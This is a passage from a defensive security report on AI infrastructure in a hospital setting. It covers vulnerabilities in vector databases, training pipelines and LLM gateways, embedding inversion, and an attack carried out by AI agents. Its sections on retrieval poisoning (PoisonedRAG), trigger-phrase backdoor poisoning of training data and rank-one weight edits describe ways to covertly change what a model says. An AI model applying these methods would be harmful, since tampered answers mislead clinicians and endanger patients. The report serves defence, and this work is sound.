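The Milvus proxy receives requests and checks who sent them. It skipped this check for requests with a particular value in the sourceID header, apparently so that Milvus's own components could communicate with each other. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* traces the flaw to trust in this header, which an outsider can set to any value. According to *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an outsider who forged the header had full administrative access and could read, change or delete everything in the database.

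The Milvus team at Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, found the flaw, according to GCVE's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-46212* estimates that about 6,000 systems were potentially affected, which is not a count of confirmed cases. Its advice to upgrade to "2.4.24 or later" could mislead readers, because each release series has its own fix and the later version 2.5.10 is still vulnerable.

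Operators unable to update immediately could configure a gateway or load balancer to remove the header from incoming requests. As with vLLM's reverse proxy, this does not stop an intruder who can connect to Milvus directly.

CVE-2026-26190 let anyone who could reach port 9091 on a Milvus server query and insert data, create accounts and change passwords. Milvus opens this port by default so that monitoring software can collect performance figures, but the developers had also attached the full web API to it without a login, according to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026). These functions stayed open on 9091 even if an operator turned on authentication for the main ports.

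The port also had a debugging address that evaluated expressions inside the running program. Access required a token, but the token's default value came from a configuration setting that was the same on every standard installation. An attacker with the token could read password hashes and the keys to the storage system that holds Milvus's files, shut down the proxy, or write files to the server, which might lead to remote code execution. Changing the setting to a random value protected the debugging address but not the open API.

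YingLin Xie and two other researchers independently reported the problem. The advisory refers to a "significant number" of exposed servers on the public internet but gives no count. The search it suggests looks for a generic error message on port 9091, which other programs could also return. The advisory reasonably treats this exposure as a sign that attackers could exploit the flaw in practice, but it reports no attacks.

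An operator who installed 2.4.24 to fix the header flaw remained exposed to this one. OSV lists every version before 2.5.27 as affected and no fix in the 2.4 series, so the operator has to move to a newer series. A hospital whose port 9091 was reachable from ordinary office machines should also replace the storage keys after updating, because copied keys will still work. Closing the port would cut off monitoring, but a firewall can limit access so that only the monitoring server can reach it.

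### Chroma: running the model before checking the login

Chroma lets a client choose the embedding model when creating a collection, because different models suit different documents. The client can also supply settings for loading the model, which the Python version of the server downloads from Hugging Face. Esteban Tonglet of the security company HiddenLayer found that the server downloaded the model before checking whether the client had permission to create a collection. Tonglet explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (2026) that the settings could include trust_remote_code, which lets a model repository run its own Python code. Chroma checked only that each setting was a simple type of value, so it accepted "true" for trust_remote_code.

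A stranger could therefore name a malicious model and have the server run its code before the login check. The server then rejected the request and returned an error, so in a log the attack would look like a failed attempt to create a collection. By then the attacker could read the stored data and any keys and passwords available to the server process.

Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers visible on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, ran version 1.0.0 or later. Since 1.0.0, Chroma has also had a server written in Rust, which does not have this flaw, and both the standard start command and the official Docker images use it. Many of the 73% may be Rust servers, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of visible servers that an attacker could take over. It does not cover databases on internal networks, such as the hospital's.

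HiddenLayer first contacted Chroma's developers on 17 February 2026 and made three more attempts before publishing on 18 May without having received a reply.

Public records do not show a fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026), last changed on 29 June, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version and does not list a fixed version. 1.5.9 may simply have been the newest version at the time. pepy.tech's *chromadb*, a page of download statistics, lists it as the latest, released on 5 May 2026. OSV's record for another Chroma flaw, *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), was changed on 28 October and still lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version, but this is weak evidence about either flaw. Operators should treat the Python server as vulnerable until the release notes for a newer version describe a fix.

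Moving the login check to the right place would not be enough. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes the same dangerous loading step in the function that changes an existing collection (CVE-2026-45833). This function checks the login first, but any user allowed to change a collection can still name a malicious model and take control of the server. The flaw goes back to version 0.4.17. Its severity score is 9.4, slightly above the 9.3 for the flaw that needs no login. The 9.3 score reflects that only demonstration code existed, whereas the 9.4 score omits that factor, so CVSS assumes the worst case.

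Tonglet proposes removing all the extra loading settings from a client's request. Hadrian, another security company, proposes removing only a short list of dangerous ones, including trust_remote_code. Removing them all is safer, because lists of forbidden items in model scanners and SGLang have repeatedly been incomplete. It would be better still for the server to load only models that the operator has approved, since a hospital needs one or two embedding models and has no reason to let a client choose others. In the meantime, HiddenLayer advises operators to use the Rust server or restrict the Python server's port to trusted machines.

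Installing Chroma does not by itself create the exposure. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, the company's AI products include a vulnerable version of the package but do not run the Python server as their default interface. One product uses Chroma only as a library inside another program.

### Qdrant, Weaviate and pgvector

According to Qdrant's documentation, a self-hosted server has no login until the operator sets one up, so an attacker may not need a software flaw to get into an exposed server. Qdrant and Weaviate have also had flaws that involve restoring backups. In CVE-2024-3829, fixed in Qdrant 1.9.0, a manipulated snapshot could make the server read or write files elsewhere on its disk. In CVE-2025-67818, fixed in Weaviate 1.33.4, a user who could insert data could choose a name that made a later restore write outside the intended folder. Both attacks require more access than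 Milvus's forged header did.

pgvector is an extension to PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database, and uses PostgreSQL's accounts and permissions instead of its own. This is an advantage, because PostgreSQL's login code is much older than that of any specialised vector database and far more people have examined it. A hospital that already runs PostgreSQL also has staff who know how to secure it.

### Recovering text from embeddings

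An attacker can often work out much of a passage's text from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in a vector database. This is called embedding inversion. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes each, has 32,768 bits, while a passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs at most about 530. The embedding is therefore large enough to hold the text, but an embedding model does not have to preserve exact wording, so researchers had to test how much could be recovered.

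Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in short texts, without their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) went much further in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained one model to make a first guess at the text and another to correct it. If e is the stolen embedding, f is the embedding model and t₀ is the first guess, each correction has the form

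tₖ₊₁ = C(e, tₖ, f(tₖ)),

where C is the correcting model. It sees the target, the current guess and the guess's own embedding, so it can judge in which direction the guess is wrong. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

The attack required knowing which embedding model produced the vectors, being able to run it many times, and training a separate inversion model for it. The first two conditions are met when a hospital uses a popular open-weight embedding model, since anyone can download the same model. But the passages in a hospital database are usually much longer than 32 tokens, and exact recovery becomes harder with length.

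Work published in 2025 relaxed some of these conditions. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov) removed the need to train an inversion model for each embedding model. The method still had to query the embedding model, and it recovered a text's key content more reliably than its wording. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues) showed how to translate vectors from an unknown embedding model into those of a known one, without any matching pairs of text and vector, and then infer sensitive facts about the documents. The translation must be learned from a large collection of vectors, which an attacker who has copied a whole database would have.

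Inversion adds little risk for the hospital group as long as the text is stored with the vectors, because an intruder who uses any of the three login flaws can read the original passages directly. Inversion matters when vectors are stored without their text. For example, a hospital may keep the passages in a better-protected system and only the vectors in Milvus, or it may give a contractor a copy of the vectors, believing they are anonymous. Similarly, if staff erase a passage at a patient's request but leave the vector, some of the patient's information remains.

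### What encryption can protect

Disk encryption protects the records if someone steals a drive or throws one away carelessly. It would not have helped against the Milvus and Chroma flaws, because the running server decrypts the data for any request it treats as authorized.

The hospital's application could instead encrypt each passage before storing it and keep the key. Search would work as before, since the database compares only vectors. An attacker who got past Milvus's login would find the text unreadable, but could still read the vectors and any metadata the database needs for filtering. The attacker's best option would then be inversion, which recovers approximate text from vectors. Inverting millions of vectors is much more work than copying the original passages, so encryption would give the hospital some protection, but not complete protection. An intruder who took over the application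 would also have the key.

Protecting the vectors is harder, because the database has to calculate with them. One approach is to multiply every vector by the same secret rotation matrix R. A rotation leaves lengths and angles unchanged:

(Rq)·(Rp) = qᵀRᵀRp = q·p.

The database therefore finds the same passages without ever receiving the original vectors. But an attacker who knows both the original and the rotated versions of 1,024 suitable vectors can calculate R with ordinary linear algebra and undo the protection for all 10 million. Someone who can submit documents for indexing might obtain such pairs. The translation method of Jha and colleagues suggests that even without these pairs, an attacker could learn a good deal from how the vectors are arranged. More elaborate schemes add noise, which makes inversion harder but the search less accurate.

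Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and it avoids the weakness of a rotation. However, it makes every multiplication far slower, and a search could involve 10 billion of them. A graph normally avoids most of that work, but it is difficult to use here because the path a search takes through it reveals which records are similar to the question. For a hospital, encrypting the passages in the application is practical now, while fully encrypted search over a collection of this size is much less practical.

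### Changing what the model will quote

An intruder who can write to the database can change the model's answers without touching the model. The intruder only has to add a passage close enough to an expected question for the search to return it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five malicious texts per target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave their chosen answer about 90% of the time. They used public research questions and knew in advance which ones they were targeting, so the figure may not carry over to a hospital. The small number of texts is more worrying than the success rate, because five extra passages among 10 million would probably go unnoticed.

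Zou and colleagues assumed that an attacker could only add text. An attacker with full write access can mount a stronger attack by altering an existing record. A vector database does not generally check that a vector matches the text stored with it, so the attacker could leave the vector alone and change "developed hives after iodinated contrast" to "tolerated iodinated contrast well". The search would return the record for the same questions as before, with the original date and source file attached. No malicious code would run, and the log would show an ordinary update.

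The ingestion program can make such changes detectable by computing an authentication code from each record's ID, vector, text and metadata, using a secret key that the database never receives. The application checks the code before it passes a retrieved record to the model. Many encryption schemes include such a check, so a hospital that already encrypts its passages may need little extra work. But the application cannot use these codes to detect a missing record. If an intruder deleted the note about the allergy, the model might tell the doctor that it had found no reaction on file. The hospital could detect deletions by regularly comparing the database with the original documents. For something as important as an allergy, it would be safer for the application to check the patient record system directly.

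The hospital should also use separate accounts for reading and writing. The chat application only needs to search, while the ingestion program needs to write, so credentials stolen from the chat application should not let anyone alter a passage. Separate accounts would not protect against the Milvus flaw, however, because a forged header gave administrative access whatever the account rules were.

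### Rules about who may read what

Suppose the hospital group gives psychiatry and radiology separate tenants in Chroma and allows radiologists to read only their own tenant. HiddenLayer found that several parts of Chroma would not have enforced that restriction.

Chroma's Python server has one built-in system of role-based permissions, and the official documentation uses it in all its examples. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) shows that this system records which actions a user may perform but not on which resources (CVE-2026-45831). For example, a radiologist with read permission could also read psychiatry's collections. The developers noted in a code comment that the system does not support rules for individual resources, but an operator who had configured separate tenants and followed the documentation might not know this.

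According to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), Chroma's older V1 interface leaves the tenant blank when it checks whether a user may open a collection, so no permission system, however strict, can enforce tenant rules there (CVE-2026-45832). Operators cannot turn V1 off, but they could block requests to its addresses with a reverse proxy.

The Rust server, which HiddenLayer recommends as protection against the model-loading flaw, does not properly separate tenants. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) explains that the server finds a collection by its ID alone and ignores the tenant (CVE-2026-8828), so any logged-in user who knows the ID can read, change or delete the collection. The Python server has the same flaw (CVE-2026-45830). Collection IDs are long and practically impossible to guess, but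 they appear in request URLs and therefore probably in proxy logs, which the hospital may not treat as secret. Moving to Rust is still sensible because it protects the server from strangers' code. Until a fix is available, a hospital that needs to keep departments' data separate should run a Chroma server for each department, with its own credentials and network rules.

Even correct rules in the database may not distinguish between doctors, because the chat application often connects with a single account for all of them. The application then has to add a filter to each search, such as a list of the patients whom the doctor is treating. It should take that list from the doctor's login and the hospital's records, never from the question or the model's output, because an attacker can influence both. PostgreSQL's row-level security can apply such a rule inside the database, which is another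 advantage of pgvector, but the application still has to give PostgreSQL the correct identity of the doctor.

The filter also has to apply before the passages reach the model. If the application retrieves everything and instructs the model not to mention certain patients, a cleverly worded question may get around the instruction. If the application instead takes the ten closest passages and then discards the forbidden ones, it may have none left, even when permitted passages ranked just below those ten. Searching only among permitted records avoids both problems but is somewhat slower. The filter limits what a curious employee or someone using a doctor's stolen account can read, but an intruder who controls the application can leave it out.

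## Fine-tuning pipelines: checkpoints, artifact stores and training data

To train its adapter, the hospital group has to gather thousands of patient letters in one place and run them through several programs, most of which leave copies behind. An intruder who reaches those copies can steal them, or alter them and so change the model doctors later use.

### What a training run leaves on disk

The run begins when staff export letters and patient details from the record system. They discard damaged files and duplicates, then pair each letter with the details the model should learn to write it from. This labelling stage takes much longer for an imaging model, because a radiologist has to outline the organ or tumour on each scan, often through a labelling server.

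A tokeniser then converts the text into token IDs. Anyone can turn these IDs back into text with the base model's public tokeniser, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Hugging Face's datasets library, which many trainers use, normally caches processed data in the home directory of whoever started the job. This cached copy remains even if staff delete the export after training.

During the run, the trainer sends figures such as the model's prediction error to an experiment tracker. These figures reveal little about patients, but staff may also have the trainer log sample letters beside the real ones to check how well the model writes. This can expose the real letters to people who have access to the tracker but no right to open the record system.

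A checkpoint is larger than the finished adapter because it also stores the optimiser's state, which for common optimisers includes two running averages for every trained weight. The group's adapter has about half a billion weights and takes up 1 GB. At four bytes per average, the optimiser's state adds 4 GB, so a run that keeps 20 checkpoints leaves about 100 GB of files derived from patient letters.

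Pipeline software adds more copies of the data. ZenML, an open-source pipeline program, saves each step's output to an artifact store so that the next step can load it. According to ZenML's *Materializers*, it saves tables as CSV or Parquet files, and folders passed between steps as compressed archives. A pipeline that exports, cleans and splits the letters in separate steps could therefore store them three times. ZenML's dashboard can also show a sample of a table, ten rows by default, which could expose data from ten patients.

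| Step | Files left behind | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and label | Exports, label files | Full letters, with names unless staff removed them |
| Tokenise | Cached token IDs | The same letters, after decoding |
| Train and log | Sample outputs, table previews, notebook output | Details of the patients in the samples |
| Save checkpoints | Unfinished adapters, optimiser state | No plain text, though an attacker may be able to recover some |
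| Publish | Finished adapter, test report | The same as from checkpoints, plus any examples in the report |

### Why attackers want the training machine

A training machine reads the whole collection of letters and holds credentials for the artifact store and perhaps for the record export. Researchers install many packages on it for cleaning, plotting and testing, and often work in notebooks. An intruder who can open a notebook without a login can run code without exploiting another flaw.

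Attackers have used this route. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* quotes a report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, confirming that an attacker executed commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a Python notebook (CVE-2026-39987). People use such notebooks for many purposes, so this is evidence of interest in notebooks rather than in training data.

Stolen credentials can also remain valid after the job they came from ends. ZenML gives each pipeline run a token that should expire with the run. Before version 0.96.4, released in September 2026, anyone holding that token could exchange it for a permanent one without the same limits, according to ZenML's *Server & SDK* (2026). Malicious code in a single job could therefore have given an attacker lasting access. Version 0.96.2 had fixed a related problem, in which tokens issued before a password change still worked after it.

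### Resuming from a checkpoint

Training software has moved away from pickle more slowly than inference servers have. Safetensors can hold the adapter, but resuming training after a crash also requires the optimiser's state, the position in the training schedule and the state of the random-number generator. Many libraries save some of these as pickled Python objects.

The dangerous file in LLaMA-Factory's adapter-loading flaw was the value head, a small extra layer that some training methods use to score a model's answers. The program loaded it without turning on PyTorch's restricted mode. An attacker could supply the path through the web interface without the victim noticing, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025). MITRE's *CVE-2025-53002* lists versions up to 0.9.3 as affected and 0.9.4 as fixed. The omission mattered mainly on machines with PyTorch older than 2.6, where restricted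 mode was not the default. Research groups often keep such versions so that they can repeat experiments.

The same omission turned up in 2026 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which tests how well a trained model withstands manipulated input. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) describes the toolbox's component for Kubeflow, a platform that runs machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. In versions up to 1.20.1, it loaded a model file from shared storage without enabling the restricted mode. Someone who could upload a file there, or choose which model the pipeline tested, could run code on the testing machine.

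Training data can also arrive as pickle files. In version 0.23.0 of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool that can also train adapters, a stranger could upload a file through the image-upload endpoint and then run their code by queuing a job that read the file as a training dataset. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68771* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.3.

Even without pickle, an archive can do damage if the program unpacking it writes files outside the intended folder. Before version 1.5.2, MONAI, a library for training medical-imaging models, had this flaw in the code that handles downloaded model bundles (CVE-2026-21851). GitLab notes that other parts of MONAI already used a safe method. The developers had missed a place, much as vLLM's developers did with trust_remote_code.

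### From one team's folder to another team's job

Suppose the group's radiology and oncology researchers share one artifact store. Oncology's pipeline includes a step that builds a filter for unsuitable letters. ZenML has its own formats for common types of data, but the filter is a custom Python object, so ZenML falls back on cloudpickle, an extension of pickle that can save almost anything. An attack could then proceed as follows:

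1. Oncology's pipeline saves the filter to the shared store.
2. An intruder with a radiology researcher's stolen account replaces the file with a malicious one.
3. Oncology's weekly training job loads the file, and the attacker's code runs with that job's permissions.
4. The code reads oncology's patient letters and can alter the adapter that the job is about to save.

The radiology account never had permission to open those letters, but it only needed permission to write to a store that a more privileged account would read.

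MITRE's *ZenML 0.94.6 Remote Code Execution via CloudpickleMaterializer* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-68772, lists versions up to 0.94.6 as affected and gives a CVSS score of 8.5, or 8.0 under an older version of CVSS. CISA's assessment in the same record found no exploitation, but it dates from within a day of publication, so it is weak evidence about whether the flaw has been exploited since.

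ZenML's developers had reason to look at this loading function earlier, because OSV's *CVE-2024-28424* (2024) describes code execution through it in version 0.55.4. ZenML also logs a warning when it falls back on cloudpickle, but the stated reason is that the file may not load under a different version of Python. A team that uses one version throughout could reasonably ignore that warning.

To fix this, ZenML now computes a SHA-256 hash when it saves such a file and checks the stored file against that hash before unpickling it. ZenML lists the check under version 0.96.3, released on 7 August 2026. An operator who relied on the CVE record's range might wrongly consider the five releases between 0.94.6 and 0.96.3 safe.

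The hash check in ZenML 0.96.3 does not cover every case. In the source code, a file with no recorded hash loads unchecked, so an attacker could look for artifacts saved before the update. ZenML announced the check only for cloudpickle files, but it saves PyTorch models and datasets as .pt files, which also contain pickle. If the attacker controls the step that creates the file, the hash will match even when the file is malicious.

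In some older versions of ZenML, an intruder with write access to the store could also use links in an archive to redirect a file to another folder. ZenML checked the archive's file names but did not reliably detect links. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2071* lists versions from 0.81.0 up to, but not including, 0.84.2 as affected.

### Trackers and labelling servers

The attacker may not need an account if the tracker itself is vulnerable. MLflow's tracking server did not properly check user-supplied artifact paths, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it without logging in (*CVE-2026-2033*, 2026). The code would run under the tracker's own account, which typically has access to every team's checkpoints.

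A researcher reported the flaw on 31 July 2025, and the public advisory followed on 13 February 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) links to the code change, pull request 19260, but does not name a fixed version, so operators have to look for the change in MLflow's release history.

MONAI Label, a separate program from the MONAI library, is a server that radiologists use to label scans and train imaging models. Suriq's Jack (2026) points out in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* that research groups often run it on a workstation that the central IT department does not update. When a user uploaded a scan, the server built the file path from a name in the request without checking that the path stayed inside the data folder, so a user could save files outside it. A standard installation has no login,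 and even with logins turned on, an ordinary annotator's account was enough to exploit the flaw.

In September 2026 an attacker used AI agents to find and exploit this flaw at a university in East Asia. Amazon's security researchers could reconstruct the attack because the attacker had left the agents' control panel open on the internet. The agents first spent about 16 hours on one university's Redis database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on a GPU server, both without success, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. On the MONAI Label server, they went from mapping the application to writing files in about 11 minutes.

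Reed (2026) notes in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the agents took control of the machine in a later session, not within the 11 minutes that a headline gave for root access. They planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then used MONAI Label's training feature to start a new Python process, which ran the file as root. The same agents quickly broke into the server without a login but failed to break into the password-protected one, though three targets are too few to support a general rule.

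The developers merged a fix for the MONAI Label flaw into the source code on 19 October, but The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) found no installable version containing it on 21 November. Version 0.8.6 appeared the next day, so anyone could study the fix for 34 days before most operators could install it. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November.

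According to Suriq's Jack, operators should upgrade directly to 0.8.8, released on 25 November, because it fixes two more critical flaws. Updating does not remove a file an intruder has already planted, so if strangers could reach the old server, rebuilding it is safer than upgrading it in place.

### Stealing records and changing the model

Stealing from a training pipeline takes little skill once an intruder can read its files. Exports and sample outputs are plain text, and a cache of token IDs is nearly as easy to read. The flaws in ZenML, MLflow and MONAI Label could all have given an attacker this access. Amazon established that the attacker on the MONAI Label server had root access, which would have been enough to copy scans or change labels but does not show that the attacker did either.

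Experiments show that tampering with training data can work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 malicious documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. A larger training set may therefore offer less protection than expected.

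A false medical claim may be harder to notice than gibberish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The models made more harmful statements but scored as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. They were trained from scratch on general text, so the percentage does not transfer directly to an adapter trained on hospital letters. The benchmark result is the more useful warning for a hospital that plans to rely on a test score before release.

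An intruder can also alter a finished model without touching the data. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed individual facts in a model by editing one weight matrix:

W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are two vectors. This has the same form as a LoRA update of rank one, so an adapter could contain such a change. For a matrix 8,192 wide, the two vectors take up about 33 KB at two bytes per number. Nobody would notice the difference in size, but a comparison of hashes would reveal it.

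### Protecting a training run

The simplest way to limit theft is to keep less sensitive data. If the task doesn't require names, staff can remove them before tokenising, although other details may still identify a patient. The group can put exports, caches and logs on a temporary disk, encrypted with a key made for that run, and destroy the key when the run ends. This makes everything on the disk unreadable, including forgotten copies. It does not cover the artifact store, which needs its own expiry dates.

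A separate store for each team would have blocked the route from radiology to oncology. If teams must share a store, each job should be able to write only to a new folder for its own run, and no ordinary account should be able to overwrite a finished file. The store has to enforce these limits, because code running inside a job can bypass rules written into the pipeline.

Developers can often convert ZenML's custom objects to JSON or Parquet files with a little code. Optimiser state is harder to convert, so a trainer should load it in the restricted mode and resume only from checkpoints that its own run wrote. For old ZenML artifacts without a hash, it is safer to run the original step again than to load a file that someone may have replaced.

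Researchers can develop their code in notebooks using invented letters, then submit it as a scheduled job after a colleague has reviewed it. This slows their work, but it means an exposed notebook doesn't give access to the full collection. A labelling server should require a login and run under an account without root privileges. These two measures would not have fixed the flaw in MONAI Label, and an intruder could still have reached the scans available to the server's account, but gaining root would have been harder.

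Against tampering, the group can record a hash of the dataset when someone approves it and have the trainer check the hash before each run. A separate account should sign the finished adapter, as with a downloaded model. Hashes and signatures do not help if the records were wrong at approval, so people have to read some of them. If 250 of 14,479 letters were malicious, a random sample of 100 would include at least one with a probability of about

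1 − (1 − 250/14,479)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

The reviewer would notice a letter full of gibberish, but would probably miss a plausible wrong dose without comparing the letter with the patient's record.

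## Gateways, workflow tools and cluster managers

Breaking into the software that directs requests and jobs can give an intruder more access than breaking into an artifact store, where they can read or alter the stored files. This software holds API keys, database passwords and storage credentials, and is allowed to start programs on other machines, so an intruder can often use it to get into every other part of the system.

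Keeping credentials together in a gateway makes them easier to manage. Suppose ten hospital applications each use three models. Without a gateway, up to 30 copies of the models' keys sit in the applications' settings, and replacing one key means changing ten applications. With a gateway, the three keys stay in one place, and each application gets its own gateway key, which staff can limit or cancel. This leaves fewer places to steal the models' keys from, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets more than they would from one application, so the gateway needs better protection than any of the ten applications had.

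Most of this software also runs code on request, because its users need that to do their work:

| Program | Purpose | Feature that runs supplied code | Intended barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Gateway | Custom prompt filters written in Python | Administrator role |
| GPUStack | Cluster manager | Custom inference backends | Administrator login, waived for local requests before 2.2.0 |
| Ray | Job scheduler | Jobs | A firewall around the cluster |
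| Langflow | Workflow builder | Python components in a workflow | A login, except for public workflows |

Once an attacker gets past the barrier, the program runs the attacker's code just as it would run an administrator's, so the attack needs no memory error or malicious model file.

### LiteLLM: from any account to every key

In October 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in LiteLLM. Both were mistakes in the code, unlike the malicious LiteLLM releases that attackers had uploaded to PyPI in March.

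LiteLLM gives each user a role. An ordinary user can call models and manage their own keys, while a full administrator bypasses the checks on which endpoints a caller may use, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*. In CVE-2026-35029, the endpoint for changing the gateway's settings did not check for the administrator role. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026), any logged-in user could use it to make the gateway run their own Python code, read files on the server, or overwrite an administrator's username and password. Woollacott's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (2026) reports that even a read-only account was enough.

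LiteLLM (2026) notes that an attacker needed a valid gateway key to exploit this flaw. That is a weak safeguard in an organisation where every application and many researchers have one. Operators could not prevent the attack by changing a setting, and the only workaround in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) is to restrict who receives keys.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, exposed the keys to commercial models. A gateway normally attaches the provider's key to a request and sends both to the provider's address. The flaw let an attacker change that address, so the gateway sent the key to the attacker's server. Check Point warned that anyone with an account could take over a vulnerable gateway (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). The risk is lower for a hospital that uses only its own models, because an attacker who cannot reach an internal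 server cannot use its key.

Palmer gives 1.83.9 as the version that fixes both flaws, but operators should not stop there:

| Flaw | Access needed | What an attacker gains | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Files, administrator accounts, code execution | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | None | A way into the gateway's database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Keys to model providers | 1.83.9 |
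| CVE-2026-59822 | None | Use of connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any account | Keys to model providers | 1.88.6 or 1.96.2, depending on the series |

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw, in which a program treats an outsider's text as part of a database command. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* places the flaw in the code that verifies API keys.

CVE-2026-84377 is the same redirection problem in a different part of the request. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) gives it a score of only 6.5. The score covers the loss of secrets from the gateway but not what a thief can do with them elsewhere, which leaves out much of the harm because the gateway mainly holds keys to other systems.

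Attackers have exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools such as databases and code repositories. On this route, LiteLLM accepted its own keys and also tokens issued by outside services, which it passed on for those services to check. If a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as an outside service's token and opened a session. A made-up token therefore gave a stranger access to the connected tools, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479*. If the hospital had connected a tool that queries patient records, the stranger might have been able to query them too.

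According to Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026), the security company Wiz saw attackers exploit this flaw on its decoy servers, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue. The attacks on Wiz's decoys included credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and command execution, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Wiz also tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key or required no login. On a gateway without a login, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator. Administrators could submit a Python filter for inspecting prompts, which the server ran as root (CVE-2026-59821). The sample excluded gateways on internal networks, where operators may be even less careful because they expect no strangers.

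LiteLLM's developers fixed these problems but still let administrators create a route through the gateway to any address, including internal addresses that could expose cloud credentials. They do not consider this a vulnerability because administrators are supposed to have that power, but this reasoning fails if anyone else can become an administrator.

### GPUStack: when the proxy makes everyone local

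GPUStack starts vLLM or SGLang on several GPU machines and manages them from one place. Before version 2.2.0, it treated any request from its own machine as coming from the built-in administrator. The rule probably seemed convenient and harmless, because a person who has logged in to the server can usually control it anyway.

GPUStack gives local connections administrator access without a password, which is unsafe when a reverse proxy such as Nginx runs on the same machine (CVE-2026-102895). When a user's browser connects to Nginx, Nginx opens a second connection to GPUStack and passes the request along. GPUStack identifies the visitor by the address of this second connection, which is 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. It therefore treats every visitor who comes through Nginx as a local administrator.

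A proxy can record the visitor's original address in a header, and GPUStack had its own header for this purpose. GPUStack accepted this header from any sender, so an attacker could also use it to claim to be local. In *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895*, Suriq's Jack (2026) warns that filtering out this header leaves the first route open, because the attacker sends an ordinary request and the operator's own proxy supplies the local address. Moving the proxy to another machine would have closed the first route but not the second.

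An operator who applied vLLM's reverse proxy advice to GPUStack and ran the proxy on the same machine would have opened GPUStack to everyone who could reach the proxy, unless the proxy itself checked logins before passing on any request.

An attacker with administrator rights could create permanent API keys and read the credentials of GPU machines and cloud providers. The attacker could also define a custom inference backend, a set of instructions for starting a model server, and use it to run any command. *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack in which intruders did this to gain remote control of a server running version 2.1.1.

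The fixed version appeared in June 2026 and the advisory on 31 July. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 9 November, 101 days after the advisory, and gave US federal agencies three days to act. An operator who waited for the catalogue entry before updating would have left the server vulnerable for those 101 days. Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, notes that keys created by an attacker can still work after the update. Staff therefore have to look for unfamiliar keys, accounts and backends, and replace the stored credentials if outsiders could have reached the old version.

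Upgrading GPUStack to version 2.2.0 is also no longer enough. Jack recommends at least 2.2.2 because of a flaw in the single sign-on, CVE-2026-102894, rated 9.1. NIST's *CVE-2026-58658 Detail* describes another flaw, in versions through 2.2.1, that let anyone who could connect to a GPU machine's worker port read logs containing prompts and answers, which at a hospital could include patient records. Cornelißen recommends 2.3.0, which also stops local users from reading the key that signs administrators' login tokens. Operators who cannot update immediately can set force_auth_localhost to true, which makes GPUStack require a login for local requests too.

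### Ray and the dispute over its missing login

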